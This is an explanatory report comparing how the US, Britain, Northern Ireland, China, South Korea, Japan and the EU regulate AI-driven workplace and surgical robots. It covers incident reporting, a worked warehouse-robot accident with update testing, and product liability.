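The main American robot standard is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. Its publisher, A3, describes it as a revision of the 2012 edition and the US version of ISO 10218. The Robot Report dates its full release to 29 October 2025. The first two parts correspond to those of ISO 10218, and the third is for companies that use robot cells.

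A company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring R15.06. OSHA (2003) explained that it can enforce an international standard only after adopting it through formal rulemaking, and that it enforces American standards where its own rules incorporate them. This can leave old standards in force. The rule on forklifts and similar trucks, for example, still refers to a 1969 design standard.

R15.06 can still count against an employer. In an older letter reprinted by J. J. Keller, OSHA explains that industry standards can be evidence that an industry recognises a hazard. If R15.06 warns of a danger and describes a remedy, an employer will find it hard to claim that the danger was unknown. However, if a company breaks a specific OSHA rule while following an American standard that protects workers at least as well, OSHA treats the breach as minor.

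OSHA (1987) told its staff that they could consult the 1986 edition of the standard, and the agency's current guidance for inspectors, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, still refers them to the 2012 edition. The guidance acknowledges that AI can let a robot adjust its programming in response to its sensors, and that this may create new hazards. It also tells inspectors to obtain the robot's risk assessment and check that the employer has kept it up to date. This seems a better way to find an AI problem than looking for a missing guard.

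### A fatal restart in Alabama

In June 2016, a machine at a car-parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama, stopped because of a sensor fault. A 20-year-old operator who had worked there for about three months entered the robot cell with three co-workers to fix it, and a robot restarted and crushed her. The group included two supervisors, according to the *Decision and Order* of the OSHRC, the independent commission that hears appeals against OSHA citations. Both the lockout rule and the company's written rules required employees to lock out the power before going in.

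OSHA cited the company, AJIN USA, for 51 violations and classed 48 of them as wilful. A judge upheld most of them in February 2023, leaving more than $1.3 million in penalties, according to OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations* (2023). In a separate criminal case, a court had already ordered the company to pay a $500,000 fine and $1 million to the woman's estate.

Nothing in OSHA's account suggests that AI was involved, and the agency imposed the penalties without a robot standard. But it acted after a death, and the appeal took more than six years, which is slow feedback for a technology whose software may change every month.

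Penalties can be much larger when a violation is wilful. Nissan paid a penalty of only $12,675 for inadequate lockout training after a conveyor cut off three of a technician's fingers that July.

### What changed in 2026

US federal agencies have begun asking about humanoid robots but haven't proposed rules for them. On 23 November 2026, NIOSH asked the public which hazards deserve the most attention and what tests would show how safe humanoids are in realistic working conditions. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists eight questions in all. The comment period runs until 22 February 2027, according to the CDC, NIOSH's parent agency. NIOSH does research and can't issue binding safety standards, so any rule would have to come from OSHA.

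OSHA's other work seems to focus on first aid, head protection, chemical labelling and heat. The summary of Occupational Health & Safety's *Regulatory Updates in 2027* (2026) highlights these topics and does not mention robots.

States that run their own OSHA-approved programmes may set stricter rules than the federal ones. California passed four laws on AI at work in September 2026, which the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presents as first-in-the-nation protections. One of them bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person has to corroborate the decision with other information. The other laws cover layoff notices and surveillance. These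 laws give workers a right to human review of an automated dismissal, but no new protection from a robot's movements.

San Mateo County, also in California, has come closer to regulating the machines. In September its supervisors voted 4–0 to advance a permit system for businesses that use battery-powered autonomous robots around workers or the public. Applicants would have to disclose each robot's manufacturer, safety record and recalls. The rest of the plan is mostly about displaced workers and battery fires, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *San Mateo County Advances Worker Protections for Autonomous Robots* (2026). The plan covered only areas outside the county's cities and still needed a final vote in mid-September.

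### How the FDA authorises a medical robot

Most surgical robots reach the American market through a route called 510(k), named after a section of the medical device law. The maker picks a "predicate", a similar device already legally on sale, and shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The FDA first checks that both have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the agency asks whether the difference raises new kinds of safety questions, and whether test data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

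Suppose a company's new bone-milling robot uses a learned model to match the patient's leg to a scan, which the older robot did with conventional software. The company can argue that the main question is still how accurately the robot locates the bone, and answer it with measurements on artificial or donated bones. The FDA may ask for clinical data if those measurements aren't enough, for example because the robot will treat a different group of patients, but most 510(k) applications don't include a clinical trial.

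A new device with no suitable predicate can use the De Novo route if its risk is low or moderate. The FDA then creates a new category with its own conditions, and later devices can use the first one as their predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show directly that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

Critics object that comparing an AI device with one that has no AI proves little about the AI. The old device can't reveal how a learned model behaves on unfamiliar patients, because it never had that problem. Small losses can also add up when each new device uses the last one as its predicate. If every generation were 2% less accurate than the one before and still passed as equivalent, the tenth would be about 18% less accurate than the original. (These numbers are invented, and good testing should catch such a decline.)

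In 2011, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, concluded that 510(k) couldn't reliably screen devices for safety and effectiveness, partly because many of the original predicates had never been reviewed for either. The committee recommended replacing the route, but the FDA disagreed that it should be abolished.

The case for keeping 510(k) is that a full trial for every modest improvement would delay useful devices and discourage makers from fixing known weaknesses. The FDA can also demand performance data on the new technology, so the comparison needn't be a formality. This defence works fairly well for the bone-milling robot, where the model does an old job and engineers can measure the result. It is much weaker for a model that decides where to cut, because a surgeon used to make that decision and there isn't really an older device to compare the model with.

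The recall studies partly support the critics, but they don't show that missing clinical tests caused the problems. The dispute over TruDi doesn't settle the matter either.

### Changing the model after clearance

A maker would normally need a new FDA review for a software change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also let makers agree on some changes beforehand, in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI, first finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

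- a description of the planned changes
- the method for making and testing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

For the bone-milling robot, the plan might allow retraining on scans from more hospitals, provided that the new version locates bone to within a millimetre on a fixed set of test cases. If it passes, the maker can release it without another application. The plan doesn't cover a version that fails, and the maker can't use the plan to change the robot's purpose.

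The law also limits how far devices can drift from one generation to the next. A competitor may use the version that the FDA originally reviewed as a predicate, but not a version changed later under the plan.

However, a plan's tests can miss unusual patients if they use a fixed set of cases. The FDA has no general equivalent of the EU's article on human oversight. It examines instructions and usability for particular devices. In non-binding principles published in 2021, the FDA and the British and Canadian regulators asked developers to consider how well the person and the AI perform together.

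### Britain and Northern Ireland

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means weighing the risk against the cost and trouble of reducing it. Those who design, make or supply equipment for work must make it safe by the same test. In the United States, OSHA's rules place no similar duty on a robot's maker.

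The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 require employers to keep people from reaching a machine's dangerous parts, or to make sure those parts stop before anyone enters the danger zone. A fault in the control system must not increase the risk. A robot that mistakes a person for a pallet may not have a fault in the usual sense. But employers must also choose a control system that allows for the "failures, faults and constraints" to be expected in use, and a known weakness in a learned model is arguably one of those constraints.

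Before a robot is sold in Great Britain, its maker must ensure that it meets the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008. The maker usually does the assessment itself. The regulations predate current AI and have no special rules for machines that learn. The government plans to update them in line with the EU's Machinery Regulation, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026). The government is also considering AI requirements as part of that work. Separate device regulations cover medical robots.

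The rules in Northern Ireland will change sooner. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies there under the Windsor Framework, Northern Ireland's post-Brexit arrangement with the EU, and so will the AI requirements that the European Commission must add by August 2028. The EU also thinks its AI Act should apply there, but as of August 2026 the UK hadn't decided whether to agree.

Great Britain will continue to recognise EU machinery requirements and the CE mark, so a maker could sell the same robot in Belfast and Birmingham by meeting the EU rules. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade expects most British machinery firms to do so anyway, because they sell mainly to the EU. It also thinks that few machines currently contain AI that would count as high-risk.

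### China

China's Work Safety Law, last amended in 2021, requires a company that introduces new technology or equipment to understand its safety characteristics, take effective protective measures and give its workers special training. These general duties would cover a humanoid robot in a factory, although the law doesn't specify how an employer should determine the safety characteristics of a learned model.

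So far, China's rules specific to humanoids are mostly industrial policy and standards. The industry ministry's 2023 guidelines on humanoids set goals for developing the industry and called for work on safety. The ministry has since set up a committee for humanoid and embodied-AI standards, which published a framework in early 2026 with a part on safety and ethics. The framework sets out which standards China needs, so it doesn't by itself require safety measures such as barriers around dancing robots.

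Chinese national standards marked "GB" are mandatory and those marked "GB/T" are recommended, so a later standard's type will determine whether it binds makers. China also has a voluntary certification scheme for robots. The rules for medical robots are stricter. Higher-risk ones must be registered before sale, and a major change to their algorithm can require another review.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires businesses that provide "high-impact" AI to take extra measures, including risk management, explanations, record-keeping and human supervision. The law lists the areas that can count as high-impact, such as medical devices, transport, energy and hiring. It doesn't list factory and warehouse robots as a separate category. A surgical robot that uses AI may count as high-impact, but its maker can meet some of the duties by complying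 with equivalent medical rules.

The duties apply to companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. A warehouse that uses a robot for its own work is probably a "user" under the Act and so has none of these duties. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Korea's older workplace rules do more than the new Act to protect people near robot arms. Employers normally have to put a fence at least 1.8 metres high around an industrial robot, or use sensors where a fence won't fit. They are exempt if the authorities accept that the installation meets a recognised Korean or international safety standard. Makers must confirm that industrial robots meet safety standards and notify the authorities, and many robots need periodic inspections once installed. The box-handling robot in Goseong, which police said wasn't an AI robot, falls under these rules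 rather than the new Act.

### Japan

Japan has had workplace rules specifically for industrial robots since the 1980s. The Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health requires employers to use a safeguard, such as a fence, to prevent dangerous contact with a working robot. Employers must also give special training to workers who teach or inspect robots and set procedures for that work.

A government notice in 2013 made it easier to use robots without a fence. An employer may do so if a risk assessment shows that the protective measures have removed the danger, or if the maker and installer have followed the relevant ISO standards. The rule makes sense for an arm with limited force and a known gripper, but it is harder to apply to an arm that chooses its own movements, because the risk assessment has to cover movements nobody has seen yet.

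The legal definition was also written for an earlier generation of machines. It defines an industrial robot as a machine with a manipulator that moves automatically using stored information, and it excludes small robots and those still in research and development. A transport cart without an arm therefore falls outside the special rules, though general workplace duties still apply. A humanoid on trial in a warehouse might also fall outside the special rules if the trial counts as research.

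Japan's 2025 law on AI promotes development and has no fines for unsafe robots. For medical devices, however, Japan has since 2020 let makers get advance approval of a plan for later improvements, much as the FDA does.

### Four points of comparison

| Place | Approval before sale | Employer's main duties | Explicit human oversight | Learning after sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None for workplace robots; FDA review for surgical robots | Remove recognised hazards, guard machines, lock out power | No general rule | Plans agreed beforehand, for medical devices only |
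| Great Britain | Usually the maker's own assessment; outside assessment for surgical robots | Reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable | No general rule | No special rule in the 2008 machinery regulations |
| Northern Ireland, from 20 January 2027 | Outside assessment for some learned safety functions | Similar to Great Britain | Yes, for autonomous mobile machinery | EU limits on "self-evolving" machinery |
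| China | No general approval for workplace robots; registration for surgical robots | Understand new equipment, protect and train workers | Not in the Work Safety Law | Review of major changes to medical devices |
| South Korea | Maker's safety confirmation for industrial robots; medical approval for surgical robots | Fence the robot or meet a recognised standard | Yes, for high-impact AI | No special rule in the robot-fencing regulations |
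| Japan | None for industrial robots; medical approval for surgical robots | Prevent contact, train workers | Not in the robot rules | Plans approved beforehand, for medical devices only |

The last column matters most for a robot whose software keeps changing. Suppose a maker retrains the model that helps its warehouse robots recognise people, and sends the new version to customers in Ohio, Birmingham, Belfast and Osaka. The customer in Ohio has to keep the workplace safe but needs no federal permission to run the update. The customers in Birmingham and Osaka should reconsider their risk assessments if the maker tells them about the change. The maker must have designed the robot to keep a log of new safety software only if it was sold in Belfast under the new EU rules. If the same maker retrained a surgical robot for the American market, it might need the FDA's agreement before sending the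 update to hospitals.

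## What must happen after a failure, and who is liable?

After a robot injures someone, the people on site should stop it, save its data and find out whether other robots could do the same. An American employer has to report a worker's death to OSHA within 8 hours and a hospital admission within 24, but nobody has to report most near misses with workplace robots. In the United States, an injured worker can usually get workers' compensation without proving fault, but needs a separate claim to get anything from the robot's maker. New EU rules make such claims easier to win, but only for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

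Suppose a company has supplied 300 autonomous mobile robots (AMRs) to warehouses in Ohio and the Netherlands. On a Monday it updates all the robots to software version 4.2, which includes a retrained recogniser that is better at identifying pallets in black shrink-wrap. When the recogniser identifies a pallet, the robot shrinks the zone in which its scanner triggers a stop, so that it can get close enough to pick the pallet up. On Wednesday, a robot in Ohio misidentifies a worker kneeling beside a black-wrapped pallet as part of the pallet, drives into her and breaks her leg.

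### The first hour

After a collision, a robot should stay still until someone has checked underneath it, because its software may fail to locate an injured person. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and started to pull the car over, dragging her about 6 metres.

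The other 299 robots run the same software, so the maker shouldn't wait for proof that the update caused the failure before acting. It could stop them all, or set them to keep the scanner's full zone on at all times. With the full zone on, they couldn't pick up pallets, but they could still move goods that people load onto them.

Somebody also has to save the evidence before the robot overwrites it. They have to disconnect the robot from the network so that no automatic update replaces version 4.2, and copy its logs and camera images before anyone restarts it. Investigators will also need the scanner settings, the map, the fleet server's messages, and photographs of the lighting, the pallet and the worker's coat.

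### Who has to report, and by when

The employer in Ohio has the shortest reporting deadline, 24 hours from the worker's admission to hospital for surgery, under OSHA's rule in eCFR's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*. If the hospital had kept her only for observation, or had admitted her two days after the accident, the employer wouldn't have had to report it. An employer must report a death only if it occurs within 30 days of the accident.

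The report must include the time, the place, the worker's name and a brief description of what happened. The rule doesn't require the robot's model or software version, so the employer could comply without mentioning Monday's update.

| Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US employer, to OSHA | A worker's death | 8 hours |
| US employer, to OSHA | Hospital admission for treatment, amputation or loss of an eye | 24 hours |
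| US hospital, to the device's maker (and to the FDA after a death) | A death or serious injury that a medical device may have caused | 10 working days |
| US device maker, to the FDA | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
| EU device maker, to a national authority | A serious incident with a medical device | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat |
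| EU maker of high-risk AI, to a national authority | A serious incident under the AI Act | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

These are maximum time limits, and the EU rules generally require a report as soon as the maker sees a likely link between the product and the harm. The AI Act lets a maker send an incomplete report first and finish it later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*.

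Article 73 of the AI Act formally took effect on 2 August 2026, as did Article 72, which requires makers to keep collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform after sale. But both articles cover only high-risk AI, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed until 2 August 2028 the rules that classify AI in products as high-risk. Robot makers therefore probably have nothing to report under Article 73 yet. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plans that Article 72 requires.

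Even in 2028, neither article will apply directly to an AMR. Matching duties for machinery with high-risk AI will come through the Machinery Regulation instead. Makers of medical robots will report injuries under medical device law, and Article 73 will add only a duty to report breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

If the accident had happened in the Netherlands, the employer would report it under national workplace law. From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will also require a maker that has reason to believe a robot does not comply with the rules to "immediately" correct, withdraw or recall it, and to inform the authorities immediately if it endangers anyone. Because this duty depends on non-compliance, a maker that sincerely blames the worker might conclude that it has nothing to report.

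### Failures that nobody has to report

If the worker had looked up in time and rolled clear, the robot would have made the same mistake, but the employer wouldn't have had to report it to OSHA, and the maker might never have heard about it. The same goes for a false alarm, a protective stop or a robot that crushes an empty pallet.

The AI Act's reporting duty won't cover most near misses either. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced draft guidance on Article 73, which contains the duty. The draft treats failures such as misclassifications, drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as possible incidents, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*. But Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*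 explains that such a failure is reportable only if it directly or indirectly leads to a serious outcome. Serious damage to property can count as such an outcome.

Medical device law is stricter. A maker has to tell the FDA about a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. The EU's definition of a serious incident also includes events that might have led to serious harm. If the same learned model failed harmlessly in a surgical robot and a warehouse robot, only the surgical robot's maker might have to report it.

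Britain requires employers to report certain dangerous events even if nobody is hurt, such as the collapse of lifting equipment, but a robot narrowly missing someone isn't on the list. The Machinery Regulation requires EU governments to send the Commission information about serious "close calls" every five years, but doesn't require companies to give governments that information. A maker that wants to know about near misses has to find them in its own fleet data or write a duty to report them into its contracts.

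### Finding the cause

The most useful test in the invented case is to run versions 4.1 and 4.2 on the camera images from just before the accident. If 4.1 recognises the worker and 4.2 doesn't, the update probably contributed. If both miss her, the investigators should look for something else that changed that week, such as the lighting, the shrink-wrap or the scanner settings.

This test can show what each version would have recognised in the recorded images, but a robot running 4.1 might have approached from a different angle and recorded different ones. A test with a dummy in a dark coat, in the same aisle and under the same lamps, would help to establish whether it would have done so.

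Even a clear result would identify only part of the cause. The recogniser made a mistake, but the robot hit the worker because its designers let a learned model shrink the scanner's zone. If the maker only retrains the model, the next mistake of this kind could also injure someone. A better repair would let the robot shrink the zone only at marked pickup points, after an independent sensor has confirmed that nobody is there.

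Where Article 73 applies, the maker must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before its investigation alters the AI system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. The maker can protect the evidence and repair the fleet quickly by leaving the robot involved in the accident untouched and keeping an exact copy of version 4.2.

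### Repairing one mistake and adding another

An engineer who repairs a loose cable can usually be confident that the brakes still work as before, but retraining a model changes many of its internal numbers at once. This can improve its response to kneeling workers and worsen its response to something else. Developers check for this with regression tests, which repeat old test cases on every new version. The table shows invented counts of the people each version missed in 10,000 test cases.

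| Test cases | Version 4.1 | Version 4.2 | Version 4.3 (repair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 people standing or walking | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| 1,000 people kneeling | 4 | 13 | 2 |
| 1,000 people carrying large boxes | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| **All 10,000** | **25** | **23** | **19** |

Each version has a better total than the one before, so a maker that looked only at the bottom row would have released all three. But 4.2 missed three times as many kneeling people as 4.1, and 4.3 missed more than twice as many people carrying boxes as 4.2. With numbers this small, some of the differences could be due to chance, so the maker should collect more cases before relying on them. It should also add the accident to the tests, varying the coat, the angle and the light.

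Rolling the fleet back to version 4.1 is the quickest repair, but 4.1 missed more people who were standing or walking, and it may not work correctly with maps or scanner settings introduced with 4.2. The maker should test 4.1 with those maps and settings first, and keep the full scanner zone until it has a proper repair.

When version 4.3 is ready, the maker can release it in stages. Suppose it has an undiscovered fault that endangers somebody once in every 2,000 hours of operation. Three robots running for 100 hours each would have about a 14% chance of revealing the fault, and 30 robots would have about a 78% chance over the same period. If the maker updated all 300 robots at once, the first dangerous event would come in less than seven hours on average.

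A staged release limits how many people a bad update puts at risk, but a small trial can easily miss a rare fault. Recording close calls makes such a fault easier to detect. If close calls are ten times as common as dangerous events and the maker records them all, a trial of three robots would have about a 78% chance of recording at least one close call in 100 hours.

Before the restart, somebody should also check which version each robot is running. A robot that was in a repair shop during the rollback could come back a week later with version 4.2 still installed.

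### How long one correction took

Cruise's recall gives some idea of how long this can take. California suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days after the San Francisco crash, and Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide two days later. In early November, about five weeks after the crash, it recalled 950 cars to change how their software responds to a collision. Cruise still hadn't resumed driverless service when General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

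Cruise also admitted in 2024 that it had given federal investigators a false report, which did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian. A reporting deadline achieves little if the company that holds the video leaves out the most important part of what happened.

These were cars on public roads, and the United States has a dedicated regulator and a public recall register for them. It has no equivalent register for workplace robots, so outsiders usually can't find out how long a maker took to fix a fleet of warehouse robots.

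### When an update needs a fresh assessment

Most updates don't require a maker to have its robot assessed again. The Machinery Regulation requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the maker didn't plan, that makes the robot more dangerous and that requires certain extra protective measures.

Version 4.2 probably falls outside this definition, even though it led to an injury, because the maker planned the change. The maker must still ensure that its robots meet the safety requirements.

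Suppose the Dutch warehouse itself retrains the recogniser so that the robots can also pick up cages of loose goods. If this creates a new danger, and the robots need an extra sensor connected to the safety controller, the warehouse has probably made a substantial modification. It then becomes the manufacturer of the modified robots and has to assess them and declare that they comply. Fitting a tall rack that makes the robots likely to tip over could also be a substantial modification, if they then need extra protection to keep them stable.

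The AI Act has a different test for high-risk systems. A change is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects compliance with the Act's main requirements, or if it changes the system's purpose.

Under the EU's new liability rules, a product counts as newly supplied if a software update or an AI system's continued learning substantially modifies it (DataGuidance). An older robot can therefore come under the new rules (Product Law Perspective, 2026). For a robot sold in June 2024 and substantially modified in March 2027, the ten-year limit on claims would run to March 2037 instead of June 2034.

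### Compensation and lawsuits

The worker in Ohio would normally start with workers' compensation, which covers treatment and part of her lost wages, whoever was at fault. In return, she usually can't sue her employer. Workers' compensation doesn't normally pay for pain and suffering, which is one reason injured workers sue other companies.

She could sue the robot's maker, the supplier of the recogniser, or the integrator, which set up the robots at the site. They would probably blame one another. The maker might argue that the integrator chose an unsafe scanner zone, and the integrator might reply that the zone was safe until Monday's update. In most American states, she would have to show that the robot was defective or that somebody was careless. If she won, the compensation insurer could usually recover what it had paid her.

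A lawsuit in Arizona involves some of these arguments. In autumn 2023, a Starship Technologies food delivery robot knocked down a 73-year-old parking attendant working at Arizona State University. According to the police account described in Carey's *Lawsuit says Arizona University Employee Struck, Hurt by Food Delivery Robot* (2026), she let the robot pass and walked behind it, and it reversed into her, then reversed again and hit her as she lay on the ground. She received treatment at the scene for a 10-centimetre cut near her elbow.

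The woman says she suffered a spinal fracture in addition to the injuries the police recorded, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), and her lawyers say her injuries have impaired her for life. Her lawsuit claims that the robot was defective and still in testing, and that an unnamed employee monitoring it failed to "exercise control". Starship blames her negligence, pre-existing injuries and a third party, and says she has the burden of proof. The reports from July 2026 don't mention any court ruling on these claims.

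If the police account is right, the second reversal is harder to excuse than the first, because the robot had just hit something behind it, which was a good reason to keep it still, and a remote monitor may have had time to stop it by then. Starship gave the police video from the robot, which could help establish how it moved. A court would probably also need the robot's logs to find out why it reversed and whether a learned model was involved.

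### The EU's new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, would make it easier for an injured person to get such logs. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected this date from 9 December. Under the original wording, neither directive would have covered a robot placed on the market on 9 December, since the 1985 directive covers only products from before that day.

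The new directive treats software as a product, whether or not it comes inside a robot. Makers are liable for defects even if they weren't careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider how any ability to keep learning affects the product. If the maker is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against the importer.

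A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from software or an update under the maker's control. The maker in the invented case therefore couldn't defend itself by pointing out that the robot was safe when it left the factory. It could also be liable for failing to send an update that the robot needed to stay safe.

The worker still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If the technology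 makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

Makers keep one defence that could matter for learned models. They aren't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though countries may limit this defence. A maker might argue that nobody could have predicted the mistake with the dark coat and the black pallet, but that argument looks weak if an ordinary regression test on kneeling people would have revealed it.

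The directive also separates the worker's claim from disputes between companies. If the employer contributed to the accident by taking down a fence, the maker may still owe the worker full compensation and would then have to seek a contribution from the employer under national law. The worker's own carelessness can reduce her compensation. The employer can't use the directive to claim for damaged stock, because it doesn't cover property used only for business.

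Claims against a company that only used the robot still depend mainly on national law and workers' insurance. The Commission proposed separate rules to help people prove that somebody's fault in making or using AI had harmed them, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

An injured person normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. But the Machinery Regulation only requires the robot's record of safety decisions to last for one year, and a court can't order a maker to disclose a record it no longer has. A worker who may want to sue should therefore write to the maker and the employer within weeks of the accident, asking them to keep the data.
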